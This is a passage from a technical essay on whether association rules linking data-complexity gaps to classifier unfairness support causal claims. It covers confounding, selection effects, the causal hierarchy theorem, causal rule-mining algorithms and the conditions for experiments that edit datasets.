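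A stronger rule would not have helped the engineer. If every biased dataset had a gap and an unfair classifier, and no other dataset had either, the rule would have a confidence of 1 and a lift of 2, the highest possible here. The gap could still have no effect. The engineer couldn't discover this even with a complete record of which datasets were biased, because all of the biased datasets and none of the others would have a gap.

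In the original example such a record does reveal it, because the unfair share is 80% in both cells of the top row. But an imperfect record leaves part of the false association in place. Suppose an auditor misjudges one in ten biased datasets and one in ten unbiased ones, whether or not they have a gap. Among the 50 datasets she flags as biased, 29 of the 37 with a gap would be unfair on average (78%), compared with 8 of the 13 without one (62%). She might report that the gap matters even after accounting for label bias. Suppes also warns of the opposite error. Someone who searches the data afterwards can nearly always construct an event that makes a prima facie cause look spurious, so a proposed common cause also needs testing on new data.

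Strength does count for something, because a weak common cause cannot produce a strong rule by itself. If the gap has no effect and a single yes-or-no common cause explains the whole association, then

P(Y | X) / P(Y | not X) ≤ P(C | X) / P(C | not X),

where C is the common cause. In words, C must exceed the rule in how unevenly it divides between datasets with and without a gap, or at least match it. For the rule about the 33 datasets, the left side is 97% divided by 22.5%, or 4.3. The mere presence of a flaw in the data cannot be the explanation, since all 33 datasets with a gap had a flaw but so did 39 of the other 40. A strong dose of certain flaws could be.

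### What the design of the 73 datasets supports

Suárez Ferreira and colleagues intervened by switching the bias mechanisms on, so their results support causal claims, at least for simulated people, such as "historical bias on Q widens the C2 gap" and "historical bias on Q lowers the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions".

The complexity gap and the fairness metric both took whatever values followed from the mechanism. Nobody set the gap directly, so the results don't show that changing the complexity would change the fairness. The 24 rules would be the same whether the gap were a mediator, a side effect or some of each.

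The study generated only one dataset at each setting, so we can't separate the effect of the gap from that of the mechanism by comparing datasets that have the same mechanism at the same strength but different gaps. Generating a hundred datasets at each setting would help only a little, because the gaps would differ only through random sampling, which can also affect fairness directly.

Comparing different mechanisms is more informative. If the mechanisms affected unfairness only through the gap, datasets with equal gaps should be about equally unfair whichever mechanism produced them. Plain undersampling fails this test for the metrics it changed most, since it produced large gaps but almost no unfairness. The prediction could still hold for C2, but agreement between some of the scenarios would be weaker evidence than it seems. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which uses the same generator, points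 out that measurement bias and historical bias on the label are mathematically equivalent in that generator and have separate parameters only to represent their different origins. Both scenarios use the same twelve strengths, so twelve of the 73 datasets essentially repeat another twelve.

### When the gap and the unfairness measure the same thing

A cause must also be distinct from its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), this means that neither may be part of the other or follow logically from it. Some of the mined rules come close to breaking this condition.

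C2 is the clearest case. It depends only on a group's base rate, and an accurate classifier's rate of favourable predictions has to be near the base rate. Each wrong prediction changes the number of favourable predictions by one, so the two rates can differ by no more than the group's error rate. It follows that

size of statistical parity difference ≥ difference in base rates − sum of the two groups' error rates.

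If two groups have base rates of 60% and 30%, their C2 values are 0.08 and 0.28, a gap of 0.20. Suppose a classifier is correct for 92% of the people in each group. Its errors can reduce the 0.30 difference in base rates by at most 0.08 per group, so its statistical parity difference must be at least 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 in size. That classifier would count as unfair in the study, and one can predict this without knowing anything about causes.

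The same inequality limits how accurate a fair classifier can be. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that when base rates differ, no classifier that gives both groups favourable predictions at the same rate can have a small combined error on the two groups. According to *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), such a classifier's error rate on at least one group must be at least half the difference in base rates, so at least 15% in this example.

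Training a classifier on different labels will usually change its predictions, and changing the base rates may well change the statistical parity difference. But the mined rule adds little evidence for this, because accuracy alone would produce the association. The C2 gap is also the wrong thing to change, since it can be zero while the base rates still differ.

Other complexity metrics are error rates of simple classifiers. Lorena and colleagues define L2 as the share of cases that a linear classifier gets wrong, and L3 as its error rate on blended cases. N3 is the error rate of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest case. Only L3 appears in the mined rules, and both of its rules concern logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier. The rules therefore mean roughly that if one linear classifier makes more errors on one group, another will treat the groups unequally.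 Suárez Ferreira and colleagues concede that these results "may be straightforward".

N1 is closer to an error rate than its definition suggests. The network used to compute it has the shortest possible total length, so it includes the link from each case to its nearest neighbour (if no distances are tied). Any case whose nearest neighbour has the opposite label is therefore a borderline point, so N1 can never be lower than N3, the error rate of a one-neighbour classifier. The N1 rule for equal opportunity under the nearest-neighbour method may therefore hold largely because one-neighbour and ten-neighbour classifiers tend to misclassify the same people.

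This overlap is only partial. The researchers computed complexity from each group's data alone, while the fairness metrics describe one classifier trained on both groups. N3 also counts every kind of error, whereas equal opportunity concerns only people whose true label is favourable. Two groups could both have an N3 of 10% even if a lender's mistakes were all wrongful refusals in one group and all wrongful approvals in the other. The N1 rules could therefore have been false, so they are more informative than the C2 rules about statistical parity. But even where two metrics overlap, lowering one may not reduce the difficulty they both measure.

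### Associations created by choosing datasets and thresholds

The choice of which datasets to include can also create an association. Adding datasets that have neither a gap nor an unfair result makes unfairness rarer overall without changing a rule's confidence, so it can raise the rule's lift from 1 to above 1.

Including the 14 such datasets in the artificial data multiplies the lift of every mined rule by 73/59, or 1.24. Four of the 24 rules have a lift below 1.24, so without those datasets their lifts would fall below 1 and the associations would reverse. For example, under the nearest-neighbour method, 9 of the 33 datasets with a C2 gap (27%) were unfair by equal opportunity, compared with 10 of the 26 others (38%) that remain after dropping the 14.

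Any study of bias needs some clean cases, so it was reasonable to include the 14 clean datasets. But the sign of these four associations depends on how many of them the researchers generated. This is another form of the common-cause problem, because the clean datasets, unlike most of the others, lack any flaw that produces either a gap or unfairness. One of the four rules, from C2 to predictive parity under decision trees, held in 14 of 18 real problems, so a rule that reverses in the simulation may still be useful elsewhere.

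Real collections also involve selection. Imagine 200 datasets in which gaps and unfairness are unrelated, with 50 datasets in each of the four combinations. The editors of a teaching collection keep all the datasets with both, as examples of bias, and all the datasets with neither, as clean comparisons. They keep only half of the mixed cases because these are harder to explain. The collection then has 150 datasets, of which 75 are unfair. Of the 75 datasets with a gap, 50 are unfair. The rule "gap → unfair" therefore has a lift of 1.33, entirely because of how the editors chose the datasets.

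Other preferences would do the opposite. If the editors rejected only the 50 datasets with neither, the lift would be 0.75, and this might hide a real positive association. Selecting on unfairness alone could not create an association, although it would change the rule's confidence. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues took their 30 real problems from a catalogue of datasets for fairness research and from other work on classification. Datasets may have entered that literature because someone had noticed a disparity. This would be fairly harmless unless the gaps also affected which datasets attracted attention.

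Thresholds select rules in a similar way. If two properties are unrelated, chance will give them a lift above 1 about half the time, and a miner that keeps only lifts above 1 will report only positive associations. *Discovering Reliable Causal Rules* (Budhathoki, Boley and Vreeken, 2020) describes a related problem in searches for the strongest rules. Estimates based on few records vary widely from sample to sample, so the search favours rules whose estimates happen to be too high. This may partly explain why the lift of the N1 rule for equal opportunity under the nearest-neighbour method fell from 3.49 to 1.39 on the real problems. The two lifts aren't fully comparable, however, because this kind of unfairness was more common in the real data, which limited the lift of any rule about it to 2.5. Tuning the cut-off for unfairness would have made the problem worse, but the researchers took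 theirs from an existing description of the metrics.

### Why more records would not settle the question

The decision tree was unfair on 32 of the 33 datasets with a C2 gap and on 9 of the 40 without one. Larger samples would reduce the role of luck, but even if we knew these proportions exactly, from millions of datasets, they wouldn't show what would happen if someone changed the gap.

In one possible world, the gap directly affects fairness and the two have no common cause. In another, a hidden variable has four values, occurring in the proportions 32, 1, 9 and 31. Each value determines both whether there is a gap and whether the classifier is unfair, and the gap itself has no effect on fairness.

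| Probability of an unfair classifier | The gap has the whole effect | A hidden variable has the whole effect |
|---|---|---|
| Observed with a gap | 97% | 97% |
| Observed without a gap | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| After someone creates a gap | 97% | 56% |
| After someone removes the gap | 22.5% | 56% |

Every mined rule would have the same support, confidence and lift in both worlds. Knowing that the gap came first doesn't help distinguish them either, since the hidden variable could have come even earlier.

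In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that this problem is general. They work with structural causal models, which give an equation for how each variable gets its value from other variables and unobserved background factors, along with the probabilities of those factors. A model determines three layers of facts: what an observer would see, what would follow from interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The causal hierarchy theorem says that for almost every model, the facts in a lower layer do not determine all the facts in the layers above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

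There are no exceptions for the step from observation to intervention. Whatever the true model is, another model gives the same observable probabilities but a different result for some intervention. If the variables are associated, the proof builds this other model as in the table, by making every variable depend on a single hidden factor. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar conclusion using a topological notion of size. They show that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligibly small in this topological sense.

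The true effect can have the opposite sign to the association. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which doctors tend to give a drug to patients with high blood pressure. Only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop high blood pressure, and they are likely to survive anyway. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. As a mined rule, "drug → survival" would have a lift of 1.68, about the same as the rules that link C2 to statistical parity. Yet 25% of people would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did, because it harms the three quarters who have no resistance.

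Causal inference from observed data remains possible despite the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. Researchers can often answer a question about an intervention by combining observations with a causal graph. The theorem shows that the graph, or some other causal assumption, has to come from outside the table of records, and a miner that uses only counts has no such assumption.

### What a rule can do without a causal claim

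A complexity gap can still serve as a warning even if it doesn't cause unfairness. On the real problems, the C2 gap's warnings about statistical parity under logistic regression were right in 16 of 18 cases. Assuming that every dataset would be unfair would have been right in 20 of 30, so the warnings added some information.

The warning depends on the mix of datasets staying roughly the same. In the example of 100 datasets, a gap means a 68% chance of unfairness when half the datasets have label bias. If only a tenth had it, a gap would mean a 38% chance. The warning also stops working if people respond by closing the gap. If they closed every gap in the example, 50% of the datasets without a gap would be unfair, up from 32%, and a team that relied on the absence of a gap would be falsely reassured.

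An early warning may also save little time, because a team with labelled data can often train a logistic regression and measure its unfairness directly faster than it can compute the complexity metrics. N1 requires the distance between every pair of cases in a group. The Adult dataset, one of the 30 real problems, has 45,222 rows, so even after splitting it by sex, a program has to compare at least half a billion pairs. C2 takes almost no time, but so does comparing the base rates. The warning seems most useful before a team has chosen a classifier, when a gap may suggest which kinds of model to check most carefully.

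Rules can also help researchers decide what to test, which is how Suppes used prima facie causes. He discusses a study of 8,278 Norwegian men in which 14 of 19 cases of certain lung cancers occurred among the 32% with a low intake of vitamin A. The rule "low intake → lung cancer" has a lift of 2.3. Suppes thought the results justified further research but were too fragile to support advising heavy smokers to eat lots of carrots.

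So far, the rule from an N1 gap to statistical parity under decision trees looks like a better candidate for an experiment than most of the C2 rules, although its lift is lower than some of theirs. The rule doesn't follow from base rates alone, and its lift stays above 1, at 1.18, without the 14 clean datasets. It also held in 8 of the 9 real problems with an N1 gap, while only 6 of the other 21 were unfair.

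A list ranked in this way will still leave out some real causes. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so the records show no association between treatment and recovery. Treating everyone would raise recovery to three quarters, because the only patients who would benefit are among those who currently go untreated. A miner that keeps only rules with a lift above 1 would discard this effective treatment, because its lift is exactly 1. Bonchi and colleagues therefore go too far in calling Suppes's conditions necessary for causation.

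## Rule mining designed to estimate causal effects

Since the late 1990s, several researchers have tried to build causal tests into rule miners. Some look for patterns among three variables that only certain causal graphs could produce. Others treat each association rule as a hypothesis and compare records that are alike except for the antecedent. All of these methods rely on assumptions that can't be established from the records, and most of these assumptions fail for complexity gaps.

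### Inferring direction from three variables

Cooper (1997), in *A Simple Constraint-Based Algorithm for Efficiently Mining Observational Databases for Causal Relationships*, proposes examining three variables at a time. One of them, W, must be something that none of the other recorded variables causes, such as a patient's sex in a hospital database. The method concludes that X causes Y if the data pass three tests:

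- W and X are associated;
- X and Y are associated;
- W and Y are unrelated among records with the same value of X.

The test for unrelatedness rules out a confounder. If X and Y had a hidden common cause, or if Y caused X, then X would be a collider on a path from W to Y, and adjusting for X would create an association between W and Y. Cooper lists 96 causal graphs that could connect the three variables, with or without hidden common causes, and only three would pass every test. In all three, X causes Y and the two have no hidden common cause.

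This reasoning assumes that there are no feedback loops and that the way records entered the database introduced no bias. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that causal influences never cancel out exactly. The effective treatment with a lift of exactly 1 violates faithfulness.

The statistical tests must also give the right answers, which is a strong assumption because the method treats a failure to find an association as evidence that there is none. For yes-or-no variables, the usual chi-squared statistic equals the number of records times the squared correlation. To be significant at the 0.05 level, a correlation must exceed about 0.23 with 73 records and 0.36 with 30. A small table can therefore pass the third test just because it has too few records to detect an association.

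Cooper's method returns few relationships from large databases. *A simulation study of three related causal data mining algorithms* describes an earlier application to 41,000 records of infant births and deaths, with 87 attributes. The method returned nine relationships, and the researchers judged eight of them plausibly causal.

*Scalable Techniques for Mining Causal Structures* (Silverstein, Brin and colleagues, 1998) added a pattern that doesn't require knowing that any variable is uncaused. If B and C are unrelated, but each is associated with A and they become associated after adjusting for A, the method treats A as a collider and concludes that B and C both cause it. But the same pattern will appear when neither B nor C causes A if one hidden variable affects both A and B and another affects both A and C.

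An error in one test can also affect many causal conclusions. When applied to census data from Washington state, the method produced the result that having a sales job and being the head of a household each cause people not to finish high school. Silverstein and colleagues call this clearly false, because people leave school before they get a job or a house. They suspect that the test wrongly classified sales jobs and heading a household as unrelated, a result that underlay 20 causal conclusions. In 3,056 news articles, the method found 73,074 causal relationships between words, including "prime" causing "minister" and "minister" causing "prime".

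The artificial fairness datasets seem well suited to Cooper's tests, because the researchers chose the bias mechanism, so neither the gap nor the unfairness could have caused it. Let W be whether a dataset comes from one of the scenarios that produced no gaps (no flaw, measurement bias on R, or R omitted), X whether it has a C2 gap, and Y whether a decision tree is unfair on it by statistical parity. W is associated with X, and X with Y. But among the 40 datasets without a C2 gap, the tree was unfair on none of the 14 from those scenarios and on 9 of the other 26. If W and Y were unrelated among these 40, the probability of a split this extreme would be about 0.011, before allowing for the similarity of datasets within a scenario.

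The third test therefore fails, so Cooper's method would not identify the gap as a cause of unfairness. This failure does not show that the gap has no effect. Gaps too small to reach the cut-off might account for some of the unfairness in the 26 flawed datasets. Conditioning on a coarse version of a mediator also leaves part of the association in place, so the test can fail even when the whole effect runs through the gap.

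### Matching records that differ in the antecedent

Li and colleagues' algorithm turns each mined rule X → Y into a cohort study, a method borrowed from medicine that compares people exposed to a suspected cause with similar people who were not.

1. It keeps the rule if it has enough support and an odds ratio above 1. The odds of Y are the number of records with Y divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio divides the odds among records with X by the odds among the others.
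2. It chooses control variables. It starts with every other recorded variable and drops those that have no association with Y. It also drops "exclusive" variables, which almost never occur together with X or almost never occur without it.
3. It pairs each record that has X with one that lacks X but has the same values for all the controls. If several records match, it picks one at random without looking at Y.
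4. It counts the pairs in which only the record with X has Y (n₁₂) and those in which only the record without X has Y (n₂₁). Pairs with the same outcome don't affect the result.
5. It calculates the odds ratio n₁₂/n₂₁ and a confidence interval, and calls the rule causal if the whole interval lies above 1.

The 95% confidence interval runs from

exp[ln(n₁₂/n₂₁) − 1.96 √(1/n₁₂ + 1/n₂₁)] to exp[ln(n₁₂/n₂₁) + 1.96 √(1/n₁₂ + 1/n₂₁)].

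If 30 pairs support the rule and 15 contradict it, the odds ratio is 2 and the interval runs from 1.08 to 3.72, so the rule passes. With 10 pairs against 5, the odds ratio is still 2, but the interval starts at 0.68, so the rule fails.

Fairness researchers often do not do this kind of matching. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* controls only for the traits named in a rule, and *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* ranks its rules by lift without any controls.

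### The salary example

Li and colleagues use invented salary figures to show why controls matter.

| Workers | Men with low pay | Women with low pay | Odds ratio, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 185 of 305 | 65 of 125 | 1.42 |
| College | 5 of 25 | 15 of 55 | 0.67 |
| No college | 180 of 280 | 50 of 70 | 0.72 |

Overall, men have higher odds of low pay than women, but lower odds both among workers who went to college and among those who didn't. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happens because only 8% of the men went to college, compared with 44% of the women, and low pay is much more common without college.

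Matching on education would produce 25 pairs of college-educated workers and 70 pairs of others. On average, only the man would have low pay in about 16 of the 95 pairs, and only the woman in about 23. The odds ratio would be roughly 0.7, so the algorithm would reject the rule "man → low pay". The 95% interval for the pooled association starts at 0.94, so the rule would not have survived even the first step if the algorithm had required statistical significance.

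Li and colleagues present the reversal as a sign that the original association isn't causal, but that depends on the causal graph. Going to college can't change whether someone was born male or female, but gender may influence who goes to college. If it does, education is a mediator, and controlling for it hides part of gender's effect. The pooled figure then describes, however imprecisely, the total effect of being a man in this invented workforce, while the figures within education levels describe the effect that doesn't pass through education, which is also causal but has the opposite sign.

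The algorithm controls for any variable that is associated with the outcome and isn't exclusive, whether the variable is a confounder, a mediator or a collider. It also cannot determine whether the antecedent came before the outcome, so the analyst has to know this.

### How well matching performed

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on 15 simulated datasets with 19 to 99 candidate variables, of which six to eight were real causes of the outcome. In ten of the datasets, every cause it reported was real. It found between about half and all of the real causes, and did worst with only 2,000 records.

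They summarised performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported causes that are real with the share of real causes reported. Their method averaged 0.83 over the 15 datasets. Two methods based on the patterns of Cooper and of Silverstein and colleagues averaged 0.61 and 0.42. PC-select, which searches more thoroughly for the variables directly connected to an outcome, averaged 0.86 but was much slower, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on a network with 120 variables.

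These simulations favoured the algorithm because the datasets appear to include every variable in the simulated networks, leaving no confounder hidden. The researchers also planted 12 combined causes across four further datasets, such as two variables that have an effect only together. The algorithm found all 12, but it also reported 39 other combinations, and nobody knows how many of those were real.

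Results on real data are harder to judge. In the Adult dataset of US census records, the researchers found 3,108 association rules about income but only 46 causal rules. Part of this reduction came from discarding more specific versions of rules that had already passed. They considered it a success that only one causal rule involved native country, compared with 22 from the method based on Cooper's pattern. Their reason was that native country "intuitively" should not affect income, but a study of discrimination has to test that assumption.

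### General rules and their more specific versions

Once a rule passes, the algorithm doesn't test more specific versions of it. Li and colleagues argue that these are redundant because a causal relationship persists under any added condition. If "college graduate → high salary" is causal, they reason, then male and female graduates both enjoy high salaries.

This doesn't follow from their definition, which averages over all the matched pairs. Suppose there are 50 discordant pairs of men. Only the graduate has a high salary in 40 of them, and only the non-graduate does in the other 10. Among 24 discordant pairs of women, the split is 12 to 12. The combined odds ratio is 52/22, or 2.4, and the lower end of its confidence interval is 1.4, so the general rule passes. But the odds ratio for women is 1, so these data show no benefit to them from a degree. The algorithm would never report this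 difference, although it may be what a fairness researcher most wants to find. With other numbers, the effect on one group could even be the opposite of the general rule.

Another of their pruning steps is sound. It drops a longer rule if the added condition leaves exactly the same records, because both rules then have the same matched pairs. This step would remove the redundant rules about a combined C2 and density gap.

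### What it means to intervene on a rule

Budhathoki and colleagues point out that "intervene on the antecedent" can be ambiguous. If a rule's antecedent is "a dose of at most 3", a doctor could satisfy it with a dose of 3, 2 or 1, and each might have a different effect. They resolve this with a stochastic policy, which means choosing the dose at random. The probability of each dose is its share of the records that satisfy the rule and have the same values for the controls.

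The same ambiguity affects complexity gaps. Suppose a C2 gap of 0.2 gives a 50% chance of unfairness and a gap of 0.5 gives a 90% chance. If three quarters of the datasets with a gap have the smaller one and the rest have the larger one, the policy gives a 60% chance of unfairness. The policy for removing the gap similarly produces whatever mixture of small gaps occurs naturally. An engineer who reduces every gap to zero makes a different intervention, so the rule's estimated effect may not apply.

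Budhathoki and colleagues define a rule's causal effect as the probability of the outcome under the policy that makes the antecedent true, minus its probability under the policy that makes it false. They divide the recorded variables into the outcome, control variables and "actionable" variables, which may appear in antecedents. The effect can be calculated from observed data if the causal graph meets four conditions:

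- (a) the outcome does not affect any actionable variable;
- (b) no actionable variable affects a control variable;
- (c) no actionable variable affects another;
- (d) no unrecorded variable has an arrow to or from an actionable variable.

Condition (c) is specific to rule mining. A rule may mention only one actionable variable, and any other that affected both it and the outcome would be an uncontrolled confounder. If all four conditions hold, the effect is

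e = Σ P(z) × [P(Y | antecedent true, z) − P(Y | antecedent false, z)],

where the sum runs over every combination z of control values. In the salary example, 60.7% of men and 52.0% of women have low pay, a difference of 8.7 percentage points. After adjusting for education, the figures are 56.0% and 63.2%, a difference of −7.2 points. But condition (b) forbids education as a control if gender affects who goes to college. The conditions thus force the analyst to deal with a problem that Li and colleagues' algorithm ignores.

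### A cautious estimate and an efficient search

To keep the search from favouring lucky results based on few records, Budhathoki and colleagues replace the difference in brackets with a deliberately low estimate. They first add one imaginary record to each of the four combinations of antecedent and outcome, so that no rate is undefined. They then subtract a penalty for small samples. At the setting they use in most experiments, the penalty is

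1/√(n₁ + 2) + 1/√(n₀ + 2),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of records with and without the antecedent among those with the same control values. With 100 records on each side, the penalty is about 0.20, and with 10,000 it is 0.02. The estimate approaches the true effect as the data grow, provided that the four conditions hold.

Finding the best rule requires a different shortcut from Apriori's, because adding a condition can make an effect larger, although it can never make a set of items more common. For each rule, the algorithm calculates the highest score that a more specific version could reach, which is the score if the extra conditions excluded every record without the outcome. If that score is lower than the best found so far, the algorithm skips all more specific versions of the rule. This approach is called branch and bound.

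In a simulation with one real cause, five irrelevant variables and a recorded confounder, the method recovered the correct rule more often than two measures that ignored the confounder. Its advantage was largest in small samples. On 18 of 22 benchmark datasets, the search found the rule with the best score in under 15 minutes. For the other four, the researchers accepted a rule whose score was guaranteed only to be within some fraction of the best. They chose the control variables for these runs at random, so the runs measure the search's speed but don't test whether its rules are causal.

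They also applied the method to 891 passengers of the *Titanic*. The top rule, with a score of 0.576, was that being a woman in first or second class raised the chance of survival. They used no control variables, so the score is the ordinary difference in survival rates (about 0.69 with the imaginary records included) minus a penalty of 0.11. It is a causal estimate only under their assumptions about the causal graph.

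Those assumptions are debatable. The researchers argued that the fare a passenger paid determined her class, and left fare out to satisfy condition (c). But fare is then an omitted cause of class, which condition (d) forbids. Omitting it is harmless only if fare affected survival solely through class. The researchers also treated age, travelling with a spouse and travelling with children as actionable, although age presumably affected the latter two.

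### Complexity gaps as causal antecedents

The four conditions show where complexity gaps cause trouble.

| Condition | If gaps are the actionable variables |
|---|---|
| (a) Unfairness does not affect the gaps | Holds unless the data record decisions by an earlier unfair classifier |
| (b) The gaps do not affect the controls | Holds for facts about how people collected the data, but editing records to change one gap can change other gaps used as controls |
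| (c) The gaps do not affect each other | Nobody can set C1 and C2 independently, because both are functions of the same base rates |
| (d) No unrecorded variable affects the gaps | Fails in real data, where the bias mechanism is usually unrecorded |

Matching on other gaps can also produce misleading comparisons. C1 and C2 can fall on different sides of the 0.1 cut-off for the same dataset, for example when the base rates are 50% and 35%. If an algorithm tests C2 while controlling for C1, many of its usable pairs will involve datasets near the cut-off. The result would depend on how the two formulas differ and would be weak evidence about the effect of class imbalance.

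The bias mechanism is known in the artificial data, so an analyst could control for it and satisfy condition (d). Overlap would then be a problem, because both methods need records with and without the antecedent for each combination of control values, and the mechanism and its strength almost determine the gap in these data.

Exact matching on both the mechanism and its strength produces no pairs, because there is only one dataset at each setting. The closest to an exception are the twelve datasets with historical bias on the label, which essentially repeat the twelve with measurement bias on the label. But two datasets with the same bias should have almost the same gap. Such a pair could be used only if one gap happened to fall just above 0.1 and the other just below, and that difference would be sampling noise.

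Matching on the mechanism alone would yield some pairs, but the datasets in each pair would probably differ in the strength of the bias as well as in the gap. For the rule about the 33 datasets, n₂₁ could not exceed 1, because only one dataset with a C2 gap was fair. Nine pairs in the other direction would be enough for the interval to exclude 1. Li and colleagues' algorithm could therefore classify the C2 gap as a cause when stronger bias had produced both the gap and the unfairness.

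The algorithm might not control even for the mechanism, because for complexity gaps it is most likely to drop the variables that are most likely to explain a rule away. For example, none of the 14 datasets from the scenarios without gaps has a C2 gap, so a variable marking those scenarios counts as exclusive and the algorithm leaves it out of the controls. Li and colleagues acknowledge that exclusive variables can be confounders. In their example, leaving storms out of the controls makes thunder look like a cause. They suggest that analysts can spot such cases afterwards.

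Budhathoki and colleagues' estimator can hide a lack of overlap. The twelve datasets with measurement bias on R were all fair and had no gap, so the unfairness rate for datasets with a gap, 50%, comes entirely from the imaginary records. Before the penalty, a gap would therefore appear to raise the chance of unfairness by 43 percentage points. The penalty reduces this to −0.55. If the analyst controls for both mechanism and strength, each of the 73 settings scores below −1, which is lower than any possible effect. The scores correctly fail to support the rule, but an analyst who saw only the total might mistake missing comparisons for evidence against an effect.

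*Causal Inference via Nonlinear Variable Decorrelation for Healthcare Applications* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses Apriori to turn medical records into rules, then weights the patients to make the rules less correlated with one another. In one simulation with 1,000 records and five variables, the error in the estimated effects was 0.88, compared with 1.05 for the best alternative. But weighting cannot supply combinations that are missing from the data. No artificial dataset has a density gap without a C2 gap, so weights can make the two gaps independent only by removing all the datasets with a density gap or all those without a C2 gap. The method also assumes that strong causal rules are always strongly correlated with the outcome, so it would miss a treatment whose benefit is hidden by confounding.

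### What the two tables of datasets could reveal

An analyst could use the artificial data to estimate the effects of the bias mechanisms themselves, because the researchers set those mechanisms. She would have to avoid controlling for the gaps, since that would hide any effect a mechanism has through them. Li and colleagues' algorithm would control for the gaps if they were associated with unfairness.

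The same data allow some comparisons between gaps. To control for C2, for example, matching would pair the nine datasets that have a density gap with some of the 24 that have only a C2 gap. Decision trees were unfair by statistical parity on at least 23 of those 24, so at most one pair could count as evidence that density matters. Matching would therefore find no sign that density matters beyond C2 for this outcome, but it could hardly have found one when almost all the comparison datasets were already unfair.

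The 30 real problems are too few for the cautious estimator, even without controls. Among the ten rules whose counts appear earlier, the link from an N1 gap to statistical parity under decision trees has the highest score, 0.004. The link from a C2 gap to statistical parity under logistic regression has the lowest p-value of the ten but scores 0.002.

Collecting more real datasets would not solve the problem for C2, because the base rates completely determine the C2 gap. An analyst who controls for base rates has no datasets with different gaps left to compare. If she doesn't control for them, she cannot separate the gap's effects from the other effects of unequal base rates.

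N1 is a better candidate, because datasets with the same base rates and group sizes can have different N1 gaps. A catalogue of several hundred real datasets might contain enough matched pairs to test it. Researchers would still need a record of how accurate the labels are, since labelling errors could confound the comparison.

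## What an experiment that changes complexity must hold fixed

Suárez Ferreira and colleagues propose editing a dataset and training again, which lets a researcher make her own comparison instead of searching a catalogue for matched datasets. Their phrase "removing or mitigating complexity sources" is ambiguous, because a complexity source could be the bias mechanism, such as undersampling a group, or a feature of the resulting data, such as overlap between classes.

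Removing the mechanism from the artificial data would add almost no information, because switching it off in the generator produces the dataset with no flaw, which is already one of the 73 and is fair. To find out whether the gap itself matters, a researcher has to change the gap while keeping the mechanism on. This remove-and-retrain experiment needs few resources to run, but it is surprisingly hard to design.

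### Four conditions on the edit

The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set out conditions that a manipulation must meet to count as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four. In the table, the manipulation is an edit to the data, the suspected cause is a complexity gap, and the effect is a fairness metric.

| Condition | What it requires of the edit |
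|---|---|
| M1: the manipulation alone determines the suspected cause | The edit brings the gap to a chosen value, whatever value the bias mechanism had given it |
| M2: the manipulation does not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the suspected cause | The edit does not also change fairness by, for example, shrinking a group |
| M3: nothing that affects the outcome by such a route also causes the manipulation | The researcher does not choose which datasets to edit, or how much, according to something else that affects fairness |
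| M4: the manipulation leaves the outcome's other causes unchanged | The learning algorithm, its settings and the test data stay the same |

M1 can be relaxed. For instance, deleting a tenth of the borderline records lowers N1 but leaves it partly dependent on the mechanism. The encyclopedia calls this a soft intervention and gives the example of an experiment that adds random amounts of money to people's existing income. Such experiments are informative if the added amount is unrelated to the other causes of income.

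Training on both the edited and the unedited version of every dataset isn't enough to meet M3. Closing a large gap takes a larger edit than closing a small one, so more heavily biased datasets will be edited more. If fairness improves most where the edits are largest, a researcher can't tell whether the gap mattered or whether heavily biased datasets respond more to any edit. Choosing several target gaps at random for each dataset avoids this problem.

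For M4, the experimenter has to decide in advance whether tuning the classifier is part of the effect. If she lets a decision tree grow deeper after an edit, the extra depth may account for the change in fairness.

M2 causes the most trouble. A learning algorithm takes records as input, not the N1 gap, which is a number computed from those records. Every effect of editing a dataset therefore runs through its records, so on a literal reading of M2, no edit could be an intervention on the dataset's complexity.

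Philosophers have argued about the same difficulty when asking whether decisions cause actions. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, considers a decision that depends on a brain state. Nobody can change the decision without changing the brain state, which has its own causal route to the action. Under Woodward's 2003 definition of an intervention, it follows that decisions cannot cause actions. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. In Baumgartner's reconstruction, Woodward's revised definition lets an intervention on a variable also change whatever that variable depends on by definition. For example, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, so testing its effect while holding both kinds constant would make no sense.

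With this exemption, an edit may change the records that define the gap but nothing else that affects fairness. C2 depends only on a group's base rate, so a researcher who changes C2 by deleting records still has to account for the group's reduced size.

According to the encyclopedia, some causal claims are also acceptable even though nobody can test them with a clean manipulation. Moving the moon might disturb the tides in ways unrelated to the moon's gravity, but Newtonian theory predicts how the tides would respond if only that gravity changed. For C2 and a perfectly accurate classifier, simple arithmetic can provide such a prediction. Nothing comparable exists for N1, so finding its effect requires experiments.

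### One target, several manipulations

Exempting definitions leaves a second problem, which the cholesterol example was originally meant to illustrate. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) imagine researchers who find that high total cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend lowering total cholesterol. The researchers don't know that one kind, LDL, causes heart disease and the other, HDL, prevents it.

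| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

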